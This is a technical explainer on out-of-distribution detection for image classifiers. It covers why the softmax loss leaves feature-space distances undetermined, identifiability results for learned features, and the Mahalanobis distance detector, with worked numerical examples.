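# Why the softmax loss leaves feature-space distances undefined, and how metric learning is used to detect out-of-distribution inputs

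## Classifiers, feature spaces and out-of-distribution detection

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It learns the classes from labelled examples and cannot answer "none of these" unless someone adds that option. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds it by deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced the training examples, which makes it in-distribution (ID), or from somewhere else. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (Masana, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car. The reader will eventually encounter a local sign missing from the training set, and a car that acts on the closest known sign may do the wrong thing.

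Many OOD detectors measure how far a new input lies from the training examples, in a space of numbers that the network computes internally, and flag the input if it is far from all of them. But the usual way of training a classifier sets no target for how far apart two points in that space should be. Metric learning, which learns distances from data, is one way to address this.

### From an image to a loss

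CIFAR-10 is a research dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so it enters the network as 3,072 numbers. The encoder, which is everything in the network except the last layer, turns these into a shorter list of numbers f(x), called the feature vector or feature. In ResNet-18, a common network for this dataset, the feature has 512 entries, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space called the feature space.

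The last layer is linear. For every class c it has a weight vector w_c, the same length as the feature f(x), and a single number b_c, the bias. The layer multiplies w_c and f(x) entry by entry, adds up the products and adds b_c. The result is the logit of class c, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

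Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the small example the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. Written out in one line, for an image x with correct class y among C classes, the whole calculation after the encoder is

$$L(x,y) = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot f(x) + b_y)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp(w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c)}$$

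Training lowers the average of this quantity over the training set by adjusting the weights, the biases and the encoder together.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, define "softmax loss" as the combination of the last linear layer, the softmax function and cross-entropy. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) uses the term for only the softmax function and the logarithm. The wider definition is better suited to questions about feature space because it includes the linear layer, which takes the features as input. Liu and colleagues also omit the biases to simplify their algebra, and report that this makes almost no difference to performance.

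This loss is popular for a good statistical reason. According to *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026), minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed training labels most probable. The same paper lists guarantees that a classifier with a low enough loss will also make the best possible predictions. These guarantees cover labels and probabilities, but not where the images end up in feature space.

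### Inputs from outside the training classes

Softmax probabilities add up to one for every input. A CIFAR-10 classifier given a picture of an apple will still divide the full 100% among its ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, even though none of them is apple. Masana and colleagues suspect that this is why classifiers are so often overconfident about kinds of input that were absent from their training data. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that they had trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. They attribute such results to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns a small addition to a logit into a large change in probability.

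In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs some 40 methods under a common protocol, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define an image as OOD if its true label is not among the classifier's training labels. A blurry photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a classifier that has a dog class, however unlike the training photographs it looks. Masana and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from the older "reject option", where a system declines to classify an input that belongs to one of the known classes but fits several of them about equally well.

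Nearly all detectors compute a single number for the input x, the OOD score S(x), and declare the input OOD if S(x) is at least a threshold λ. The user chooses λ based on how many false alarms are acceptable in the application, so research on detection mostly focuses on the score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score available, the largest of the softmax probabilities. Reversing its sign makes high values mean "more outlying":

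$$S(x) = -\max_c p_c(x)$$

where p_c(x) is the probability of class c. In the three-class example above the score is −0.844. This maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is a post-hoc method: it works on a classifier that somebody has already trained, with no retraining. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the same paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and five years on its baseline was still not trivial to beat.

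Some outliers are harder to detect than others. Zhang and colleagues split their test datasets into near-OOD, which resembles the training classes, and far-OOD, which is clearly different from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. Its classes, such as bottles and apples, are different, but its images come from the same original collection and also show single objects. SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, is far-OOD.

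### Measuring a detector

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything scores well when outliers are rare. Researchers mostly report two other measures.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more outlying score than a randomly chosen ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

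FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector gives 20 ID images the scores 1 to 20, and four OOD images the scores 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The outlier at 12.5 scores higher than 12 ID images, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other two score higher than all 20. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 70 of the 80 possible pairs of an OOD and an ID image, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. For FPR95, the threshold is 20, so that the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID images. It also accepts the outliers at 12.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is 50%, which is bad even though the AUROC looks respectable.

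Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers differ on which group they call "positive". Swapping the groups and reversing the scores leaves AUROC the same, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it changes FPR95. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), counts ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Version 1.5 counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the example, catching all four outliers means lowering the threshold to 12.5 and wrongly flagging eight ID images, or 40%. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) reports the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is 100% minus FPR95.

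Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but MSP still distinguished noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher confidence and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of scenes as the out-of-distribution inputs, they measured an AUROC of 95%.

MSP did less well in later tests under the common protocol. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that MSP had an AUROC of 88.03% on near-OOD data and 90.73% on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, with a larger network, ResNet-50, the figures were 76.02% and 85.23%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MSP did better on near-OOD data (80.27%) than on far-OOD data (77.76%). On the CIFAR benchmarks, "near" and "far" describe the content of the images, which does not always predict how hard detection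 will be. Resemblance is difficult to define across ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets there by how well detectors did on them.

### Distances between features

MSP uses only the network's output probabilities, of which there are ten for CIFAR-10. A distance-based detector instead uses the 512 numbers in the feature vector f(x). Its score might be the distance from f(x) to the nearest training example or to the nearest class mean, which is the average feature vector of a class's training examples. Both scores require choosing a definition of distance.

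In mathematics, a metric is a rule that gives a distance between any two points and meets three conditions (Suárez-Díaz, García and Herrera, 2018, *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning*). The distance is zero exactly when the two points are identical. It is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

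Three ways of comparing two feature vectors u and v come up again and again in OOD detection. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d_E(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

Cosine dissimilarity ignores the lengths of the vectors and depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_C(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how widely the data spread in each direction, by means of their covariance matrix Σ:

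$$d_M(u,v) = \sqrt{(u-v)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (u-v)}$$

If a cloud of points has a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation between the two, a point 5 units to the right of the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 from it and is well inside the cloud. A point 5 units above the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 5 and is clearly an outlier. Both points are at a Euclidean distance of 5. The Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances are the same when the covariance matrix is the identity, meaning that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction.

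Cosine dissimilarity and squared Euclidean distance are not metrics, because both violate the triangle inequality. Many loss functions use the squared distance because it saves taking a root. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, shows the violation for squared distance with three numbers on a line. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Cosine dissimilarity is 1 for two vectors at right angles, but two steps of 45 degrees add up to only about 0.59. It is also zero for any two vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths. The angle itself obeys the triangle inequality, as Schubert notes, and for vectors of length one the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine dissimilarity.

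Squaring a distance does not change which of two inputs lies farther from a class mean, so the detection AUROC stays the same. The choice between kinds of distance matters far more. If one class mean is at (1, 0), another is at (8, 6), and a new feature is at (10, 0), the second mean is closer in Euclidean distance (6.3 against 9), but the first is closer in cosine dissimilarity (0 against 0.2). The coordinates alone do not determine which measure is right.

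Metric learning aims to learn a distance from data, because good distances are hard to design by hand (Bellet, 2013, *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*). When the data have labels, the algorithm usually looks for a distance that is small for same-class pairs and large for different-class pairs. In the classical version, the features stay fixed and the algorithm learns a matrix to replace Σ⁻¹ in the Mahalanobis formula. Suárez-Díaz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to applying a linear map to the features and then measuring Euclidean distance. Deep metric learning replaces the linear map with a neural network, which is trained to move the features until a fixed distance, such as Euclidean distance, reflects class membership. As *Significance of Softmax-based Features in Comparison to Distance Metric Learning-based Features* (2017) explains, softmax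 training instead pushes each output towards a fixed target for its label, whereas metric learning compares examples with each other and uses the labels only to check whether they match.

Most detectors start from a softmax classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that post-hoc methods assume one by default, including those that fit a Mahalanobis distance to its features. However, the softmax loss depends on features only through the logits and has no term for the distance between two features. A detector that measures this distance needs it to be meaningful, which the loss does not directly ensure.

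## What softmax cross-entropy fixes in the feature space and what it leaves free

Two networks that give every image the same logits have the same softmax loss, even if they arrange the images quite differently in feature space. A little algebra shows how much these arrangements can differ, and a two-dimensional example shows that the difference can reverse a distance-based detector's ranking.

### Stretching the feature space

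Take any invertible matrix A with one row and one column for each entry of the feature. Replace every feature f(x) by Af(x), and replace every weight vector w_c by A⁻ᵀw_c, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The two changes cancel in the logits:

$$(A^{-\top} w_c)\cdot (A f(x)) + b_c = w_c^{\top} A^{-1} A f(x) + b_c = w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$$

The loss and every probability stay the same for every possible image, but the Euclidean distance between two features u and v changes from ‖u − v‖ to ‖A(u − v)‖. Rotations and reflections leave all these distances unchanged. Scaling the whole space by a constant factor multiplies them all equally, which does not affect a detector's ranking. Any A that is not a combination of these makes some distances grow relative to others.

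Suppose a classifier has two classes, two-dimensional features and no biases. The training features of class 1 have mean (1, 0), and two new inputs have features u = (3, 0) and v = (1, 1). The matrix A = diag(0.1, 1) divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

| | Original network | After A = diag(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | (20, 0) and (−20, 0) |
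| Mean of class 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Feature u | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| Feature v | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Distance of u from the mean | 2 | 0.2 |
| Distance of v from the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of class 1 for u | 99.9994% | 99.9994% |
| Probability of class 1 for v | 98.2% | 98.2% |

In the original network, u is farther from the mean than v, but in the stretched network it is closer. If u is ID and v is OOD, the stretch raises the AUROC of the distance score on this pair from 0% to 100% without changing the network's accuracy, loss or probabilities.

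The stretch also changes cosine dissimilarity, which rises from 0.29 to 0.90 for v in the example. Cosine dissimilarity also depends on where the origin lies, which the loss does not fix. Adding a constant vector t to every feature and subtracting w_c · t from every bias b_c changes the angles but leaves the logits and all Euclidean distances the same. Re-estimating the covariance matrix Σ after the stretch keeps the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and A cancels out of the distance.

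*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) uses the same algebra to judge measures of how tightly a class's features cluster. Rotating the features leaves measures based on squared distances or cosines unchanged, but a general invertible map can change them. No invertible map changes the lowest loss that a new linear classifier can reach on the features. The paper states this for a loss that may include a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, but with that penalty the result is no longer exact because the compensating weights have different lengths. In the example, their squared length goes from 4 to 400. Weight decay can therefore favour one A over another where cross-entropy cannot, and so can the optimiser.

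Researchers who study feature geometry sometimes accept that their results depend on the invertible map A. For example, *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) tracks how the covariance of a network's features changes during training. Rotating the features doesn't change her measure, but other invertible maps can, so she describes the results as geometry in the network's own training coordinates.

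### Which stretches a network can absorb

The argument so far assumes that some network outputs Af(x). Whether a network can do this without changing its earlier layers depends on the layer that produces the feature. If that layer is linear, then f(x) = Vh(x) + a, where h(x) is the output of the previous layer. Replacing V with AV and a with Aa then gives exactly Af(x) for every invertible A.

Many encoders end instead with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their features have no negative entries, and most matrices A would create some. Even a matrix without negative entries usually can't be absorbed. For example, if A adds the second entry of the feature to the first, the new first entry is ReLU(t₁) + ReLU(t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the inputs to the two ReLUs. This sum has a kink where t₁ is zero and another where t₂ is zero, but a single ReLU applied to a linear function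 of h(x) has only one. A ReLU layer can exactly absorb only maps that multiply each entry by a positive number, reorder the entries, or do both. It can absorb these because ReLU(dt) = d·ReLU(t) for every positive d.

This is a much smaller set of maps, but it includes diag(0.1, 1), and none of the three points in the example has a negative coordinate, so rescaling the entries is enough to reverse the ranking. ResNet-18 averages its ReLU outputs over image positions before the last layer, which does not interfere with rescaling. Its shortcut connections, which add one layer's output to a later layer's, don't prevent rescaling either, but the connected layers must be rescaled too.

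A network with one more ReLU layer could compute Af(x) plus a constant large enough to keep every entry positive on all images with ordinary pixel values. The ReLU would then have no effect, and the last layer's biases could cancel the constant. But this is a different architecture, and the exact freedom of the original network is still limited to rescaling and reordering.

### Directions that the last layer ignores

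Adding the same number to all the logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax function by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits. For two classes c and k,

$$\log \frac{p_c(x)}{p_k(x)} = (w_c - w_k)\cdot f(x) + b_c - b_k$$

With ten classes, the weight differences w_c − w_k span at most nine dimensions, because the nine differences between one class's weights and the others' determine all the rest. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512-dimensional features, so at least 503 dimensions are orthogonal to every weight difference. Moving a feature within these dimensions leaves all ten probabilities unchanged. For the same network on CIFAR-100, at least 413 dimensions have this property. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048-dimensional features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,049 do.

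In the example above, the second coordinate is one of these unused directions. The input v = (1, 1) gets the same probabilities as the class mean (1, 0), and so would an input at (1, 1000).

Stretching applies the same matrix A to all images, whereas a shift along an unused direction can differ arbitrarily from one image to the next. Xu and Liu prove that if the feature has more entries than there are classes, and each class has at least two training examples, the spread within the classes can be made arbitrarily large without changing the loss or the covariance of the class means. For example, if we move the features of two training images of the same class equally far in opposite directions, both at right angles to all the weight vectors, the class mean and the logits stay the same, but the two images can end up any distance apart.

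Xu and Liu also looked for this in a ResNet-50 that they trained on ImageNet. They split the spread within classes into two parts, one along the directions in which the class means differ and one orthogonal to them. During training the first part shrank steadily, while the second kept growing. This fits the algebra, but the measurement does not isolate the part that the loss ignores, because directions orthogonal to the differences between class means are not quite the same as directions orthogonal to the weight differences.

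The Euclidean distance between two CIFAR-10 features uses all 512 dimensions, but the loss directly constrains at most nine of them. The others may still help a detector, because the encoder also computes them from the image. They may well contain information that separates bottles from trucks, although the cross-entropy has no term that rewards this.

### Different densities behind the same probabilities

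An OOD detector needs an estimate of how common a feature is among ID inputs, but the softmax loss depends only on the probability of a class given the feature. We can see the difference by asking which feature distributions would make the classifier's probabilities correct.

Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that all classes have the same covariance matrix S, and that the mean of class c is Sw_c. Up to a constant that depends only on S, the density of a feature f in class c is

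$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (f - S w_c)^{\top} S^{-1} (f - S w_c)\right) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 f^{\top} S^{-1} f\right)\exp\!\left(w_c\cdot f - \tfrac12 w_c^{\top} S w_c\right)$$

To get the probability of class c given f, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the class prior π_c, the share of inputs that belong to class c, and divides by the sum of the same products over all classes. The factor exp(−½fᵀS⁻¹f) is the same for every class and cancels. What remains is

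$$p(c \mid f) = \frac{\pi_c \exp\!\left(w_c\cdot f - \tfrac12 w_c^{\top} S w_c\right)}{\sum_k \pi_k \exp\!\left(w_k\cdot f - \tfrac12 w_k^{\top} S w_k\right)}$$

This is exactly the trained classifier, with weights w_c and biases b_c, if the priors π_c are proportional to exp(b_c + ½w_cᵀSw_c). Such priors exist for every covariance matrix S, so the loss does not determine S.

CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, which fixes the priors but not the means. Shifting all the means by the same vector Sa changes the biases but not the weight differences. If the weight differences are linearly independent, then for any S and any given priors, some choice of a reproduces the biases.

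In the two-class example, every covariance matrix S = diag(0.5, s) with s > 0 gives class means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and equal priors. Changing s leaves the class probabilities the same but can change the Mahalanobis distances. The distance of u from the mean of class 1 is 2.8 for every s, whereas that of v is 10 if s is 0.01 and 0.1 if s is 100. A detector can estimate s from the training features, but the loss affects that estimate only through the features that training produced.

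The factor that cancelled is the one that makes the density of every class fall off at a distance. We can multiply all the class densities by any common function of f without changing the class probabilities, as long as we rescale the densities and adjust the priors. The same softmax formula can also come from classes that aren't Gaussian. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives it from exponential distributions, whose features have no negative entries and become rarer with distance from zero. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) derives it from von Mises–Fisher distributions, which resemble Gaussians but lie on the surface of a sphere. All three families give the same class probabilities, but they differ in which features are common.

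### Half-spaces and confidence far from the data

Macêdo and colleagues argue that the softmax loss makes features separable but not concentrated. The points where the logit w_c · f + b_c is zero form a hyperplane that divides the feature space into two halves. The further a feature lies inside the positive half, the more strongly the classifier favours class c. This half has no centre or outer edge, so the loss does not push the features of a class into a limited region. Strictly, softmax compares logits, so the boundary between two classes is the hyperplane where their logits are equal, but the class regions are still unbounded.

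The two-class example has the same property. For an input of class 1, the loss is 0.018 at (1, 0), about 0.000006 at (3, 0), and lower still at (10, 0). Training therefore never stops pulling the feature outwards, although the pull becomes extremely weak.

They also use the word "anisotropy", which means that a quantity depends on direction. Logits are inner products with the weight vectors, so features tend to line up with those vectors, and some directions in feature space come to matter more than others. They call a loss isotropic if it depends on features only through distances, usually distances to one prototype per class. Squared Euclidean distance is not enough to get away from half-spaces. If the logit of class c is −‖f − p_c‖², where p_c is its prototype, then

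$$-\lVert f - p_c\rVert^2 = -\lVert f\rVert^2 + 2\,p_c\cdot f - \lVert p_c\rVert^2$$

and the first term cancels between classes. What is left is an ordinary linear layer with weights 2p_c and biases −‖p_c‖². This equivalence is one of the reasons why Macêdo and colleagues use the unsquared distance in IsoMax, their replacement for the softmax loss.

The half-space argument and the stretching argument are independent. Stretching shows that the loss sets no scale for distances, whereas the half-space argument is about the shape of the regions where the loss is low. An invertible linear map A turns a half-space into another half-space, so these regions are unbounded whichever A one chooses. The half-space argument concerns only what the loss rewards. It does not establish that the features of a class stay scattered in practice, since training may gather them for other reasons.

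Macêdo and colleagues connect half-spaces with overconfidence, citing a 2019 result by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf about ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. If all the pixel values of an image x are multiplied by a growing number α, the input αx eventually stays in a single region. From then on, the logit of each class c is a straight line in α, s_c·α + t_c. If one class has a larger slope than all the others, its probability approaches 100% as α grows. With two classes, slopes of 2 and 1 and equal values of t, that probability is already 99.995% at α = 10.

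"Far away" here means far away in input space, well beyond the pixel values that an image file can contain. Images of house numbers and bottles stay inside the normal range, so the theorem does not by itself explain why a classifier is overconfident about them. It does show that nothing in a ReLU network with a softmax layer guarantees that confidence falls with distance. Confidence can also stay high at a distance in feature space. Under the Gaussian reading with S = diag(0.5, s), a feature at (30, 0) lies 41 standard deviations from the mean of class 1, yet the classifier assigns it to that class with almost complete certainty.

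The two problems also affect different detectors. High confidence far from the data harms MSP, which uses the softmax probabilities. Stretching the feature space changes no probability, so it leaves MSP's scores unchanged and affects only detectors that measure distances.

### When only a linear map is left

Stretching shows that features are at best determined up to an invertible linear map. Under certain conditions, this is the only freedom. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem to this effect that Roeder and colleagues, among others, had proved earlier. The theorem applies to two networks with M-dimensional features and no biases that assign the same class probabilities as each other for every input. One of them must also satisfy a diversity condition, which has two parts. For some set of M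 + 1 inputs, subtracting one feature vector from the others must leave M linearly independent vectors, and the same must hold for the weight vectors of some M + 1 classes. The two encoders f and f′ then satisfy f(x) = Af′(x) for every input x, where A is an invertible matrix, and A⁻ᵀ relates the differences between class weight vectors in one network to those in the other.

The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal log-ratios, so for a reference class 0 and M other classes c

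$$(w_c - w_0)\cdot f(x) = (w'_c - w'_0)\cdot f'(x)$$

If the M differences of the first network are the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second are the columns of L′, the equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). The diversity condition makes L invertible, so f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x), and A is L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. A is also invertible, because the features of the first network span all M dimensions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) later states the theorem as "if and only if", and the added direction follows from the stretching argument.

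The diversity condition requires more classes than feature dimensions. The language model GPT-2 easily meets this requirement because its classes are about 50,000 possible next tokens, far more than its feature dimensions. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512-dimensional features would need at least 513 classes but has only ten. Most classifiers in the OOD literature also have too few classes, so the theorem does not apply to them, and their features are less constrained than "up to a linear map" suggests.

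Zhou and Klindt cover this case. They assume that a set of latent variables z, hidden quantities such as position or size, generates each image, and that the true class probabilities are a softmax function of W*z for some matrix W*. The rank of W*, which is the number of independent directions in z that matter to the labels, must be no larger than the number of entries in the feature. At every global minimum of the cross-entropy the feature is then

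$$f = Az + \nu(z), \qquad U\nu(z) = 0$$

where U is the weight matrix of the last layer. The part Az is linear in the latent variables. The part ν(z) lies in directions that U ignores and can be any function at all. If the feature has too few entries, even the linear part generally fails. In a simulation with eight relevant directions, Zhou and Klindt compared linear and nonlinear encoders with between two and ten outputs. Both reached almost zero error with eight outputs or more, and below eight the nonlinear encoder had the lower error.

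Reizinger and colleagues also prove that if a continuous encoder and a linear layer together reach the global minimum of the cross-entropy, the features are a linear function of the latent variables behind the images. For the proof, they assume that each class has a central direction and that the latent variables of its images scatter around this direction on a sphere according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution. They also assume that different latent variables always give different images, and that the central directions are numerous and well spread out.

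In their simulations, this depended on the setting. With five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear function of the learned features accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the true latent variables. The figure fell to 82.1% with 20 latent variables, and to 65.5% with five latent variables but much tighter classes. For networks trained on ImageNet, linear classifiers could predict most of the image properties that human annotators had marked, usually better than chance. This is good evidence that the features contain linearly readable information, but linear readability, unlike distances, does not depend on A.

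Constraining the lengths of the weight vectors can remove most of the remaining freedom. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for a related scheme in which every training image has its own label. If all weight vectors must have length one and the features can have any length, the features match the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection and one overall scale, so all the ratios between distances are correct. This is because A⁻ᵀ must keep every weight vector at length one, and if the weight vectors point in enough different directions, only rotations and reflections do so.

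The number of weight vectors needed can be large. Each one gives one linear equation for the symmetric matrix A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ, which has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries for a d-dimensional feature. Three well-placed weight vectors are enough for d = 2, but d = 512 requires at least 131,328. With only two classes, fixing the lengths does not help. In the earlier example, the stretch diag(1, 10) leaves the weight vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0) unchanged, but it moves v from a distance of 1 to a distance of 10 while u stays at 2.

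Requiring features to be non-negative also leaves less freedom in the feature space, much as a ReLU limits the maps that a layer can absorb. Zhou and Klindt prove that, if the feature has exactly as many entries as there are latent variables and training favours small features, each entry becomes proportional to one latent variable. Only the order of the entries and a positive scale for each remain free. The theorem assumes that the latent variables are exponentially distributed and that the spread within each class is the same. In their simulations, non-negative encoders slowly approached this arrangement, while encoders without the restriction kept mixing the latent variables.

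These results all concern exact equality or an exact global minimum, and the uniqueness theorem requires the two networks to agree on every input. Training compares a network's outputs with labels only on images from the training distribution. Two networks that agree exactly on all of those images may still treat images from outside the distribution, such as house numbers, completely differently.

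### Networks with nearly the same outputs

Trained networks reach a low loss but not the exact minimum, and two of them never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues therefore studied networks with nearly equal outputs, and showed in the 2025 paper that their features no longer need to be even nearly related by a linear map. They measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra cross-entropy one network incurs when the labels follow the other network's probabilities. For any positive number, however small, there are two networks whose KL divergence is below it but whose features are far from linearly related.

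In two dimensions, the first network has one weight vector per class, all of length ρ, and the features of each class cluster around the direction of its weight vector. The second network has the same clusters and weight vectors but assigns them to the classes in a different order around the circle. Every feature keeps its length and its angle to the weight vector of its own class, so the correct class still gets the largest logit, but the classes have different neighbours. As ρ grows with the features fixed, both networks put nearly all the probability on the correct class, and the difference between their output probabilities vanishes.

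Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. Raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of features is a linear function of the other, stayed at about 0.001. A corollary is that if each training image has a single label, two networks can both have a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero while their features have no linear relation.

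A near-zero loss constrains the log-ratios of the class probabilities only loosely, because cross-entropy barely depends on how small a very small probability is. If a network lowers the probability that a picture of a cat shows a truck from one in a million to one in a billion, the loss hardly changes, but the log-ratio changes by about 7. The log-ratios determine where the feature lies, and the theorem about exact equality relies on them. This may also help explain why the latent variables in the simulations by Reizinger and colleagues were harder to recover when the classes were tight, since tight classes overlap less and the probabilities of the wrong classes are smaller.

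To see whether something similar happens in training, Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with only two feature dimensions. Some classes, such as truck and automobile, were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours varied. The truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one network, and between automobile and horse in another. These two networks had almost identical test losses, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their features was only 0.55. This result illustrates the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Ten clusters also have little room in two dimensions. In other experiments on artificial data, wider networks produced more similar features, so the problem may be less severe in large networks.

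Changing which classes are neighbours harms a detector more than stretching the feature space does. Re-estimating the covariance matrix corrects for a linear map, but no linear map turns one of these arrangements into the other. If an unfamiliar vehicle's feature falls between trucks and ships in one network, there may be no corresponding position in the other.

The 2026 paper identifies a measure of output difference that does control the features. The logit distance is the root mean square difference between the two networks' logit vectors, after subtracting from each vector its own average. It treats a change from one in a million to one in a billion as large. With enough classes, a small logit distance guarantees features that are close to a linear map of each other. The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no probability ever falls below some positive number τ, in which case

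$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4\,(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

The factor on the right grows quickly as τ shrinks. For τ = 0.001 it is about 190,000, so even a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 19. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice.

They tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. On artificial data with seven classes, students trained on the KL divergence and students trained on the logit distance both matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. The mean canonical correlation between the student's and the teacher's features was 0.58 with the KL divergence and 0.999 with the logit distance. On CIFAR-100, with 50-dimensional features, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.76 respectively, although the two groups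 differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point.

A third test used artificial pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 marked attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher had learned both the class and the attribute, and a linear classifier could predict either from its features. Students trained on the KL divergence classified the birds more accurately than students trained on logits, but a linear classifier could predict the attribute from their features only slightly more accurately than chance. For the best students trained on logits, attribute accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

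## Fitting a distance after training

Any stretching of a network's feature space also affects the training features, so a detector can set its unit of distance in each direction by how widely those features spread. This works with an existing softmax classifier, without retraining. The best-known detector of this kind comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

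### The Mahalanobis detector

The method starts by running all N training images through the encoder and averaging the features of each class, where N_c is the number of images in class c:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

It then subtracts from every training feature the mean of its own class and computes one covariance matrix from all the differences:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

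All classes share this matrix. A separate matrix for each class of CIFAR-100 would have to come from 500 images, which are too few to give an invertible matrix for 512-dimensional features. For a new input x, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$D_c(x) = (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c), \qquad S(x) = \min_c D_c(x)$$

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give exactly the softmax formula. As the previous section showed, every covariance matrix gives that formula, so the match is consistent with Gaussian features but is not evidence for them. As further support, they report that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest D_c was about as accurate as the softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The fitted means and covariance therefore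 keep the class information, but accuracy depends only on which mean is nearest, not on how far away it is.

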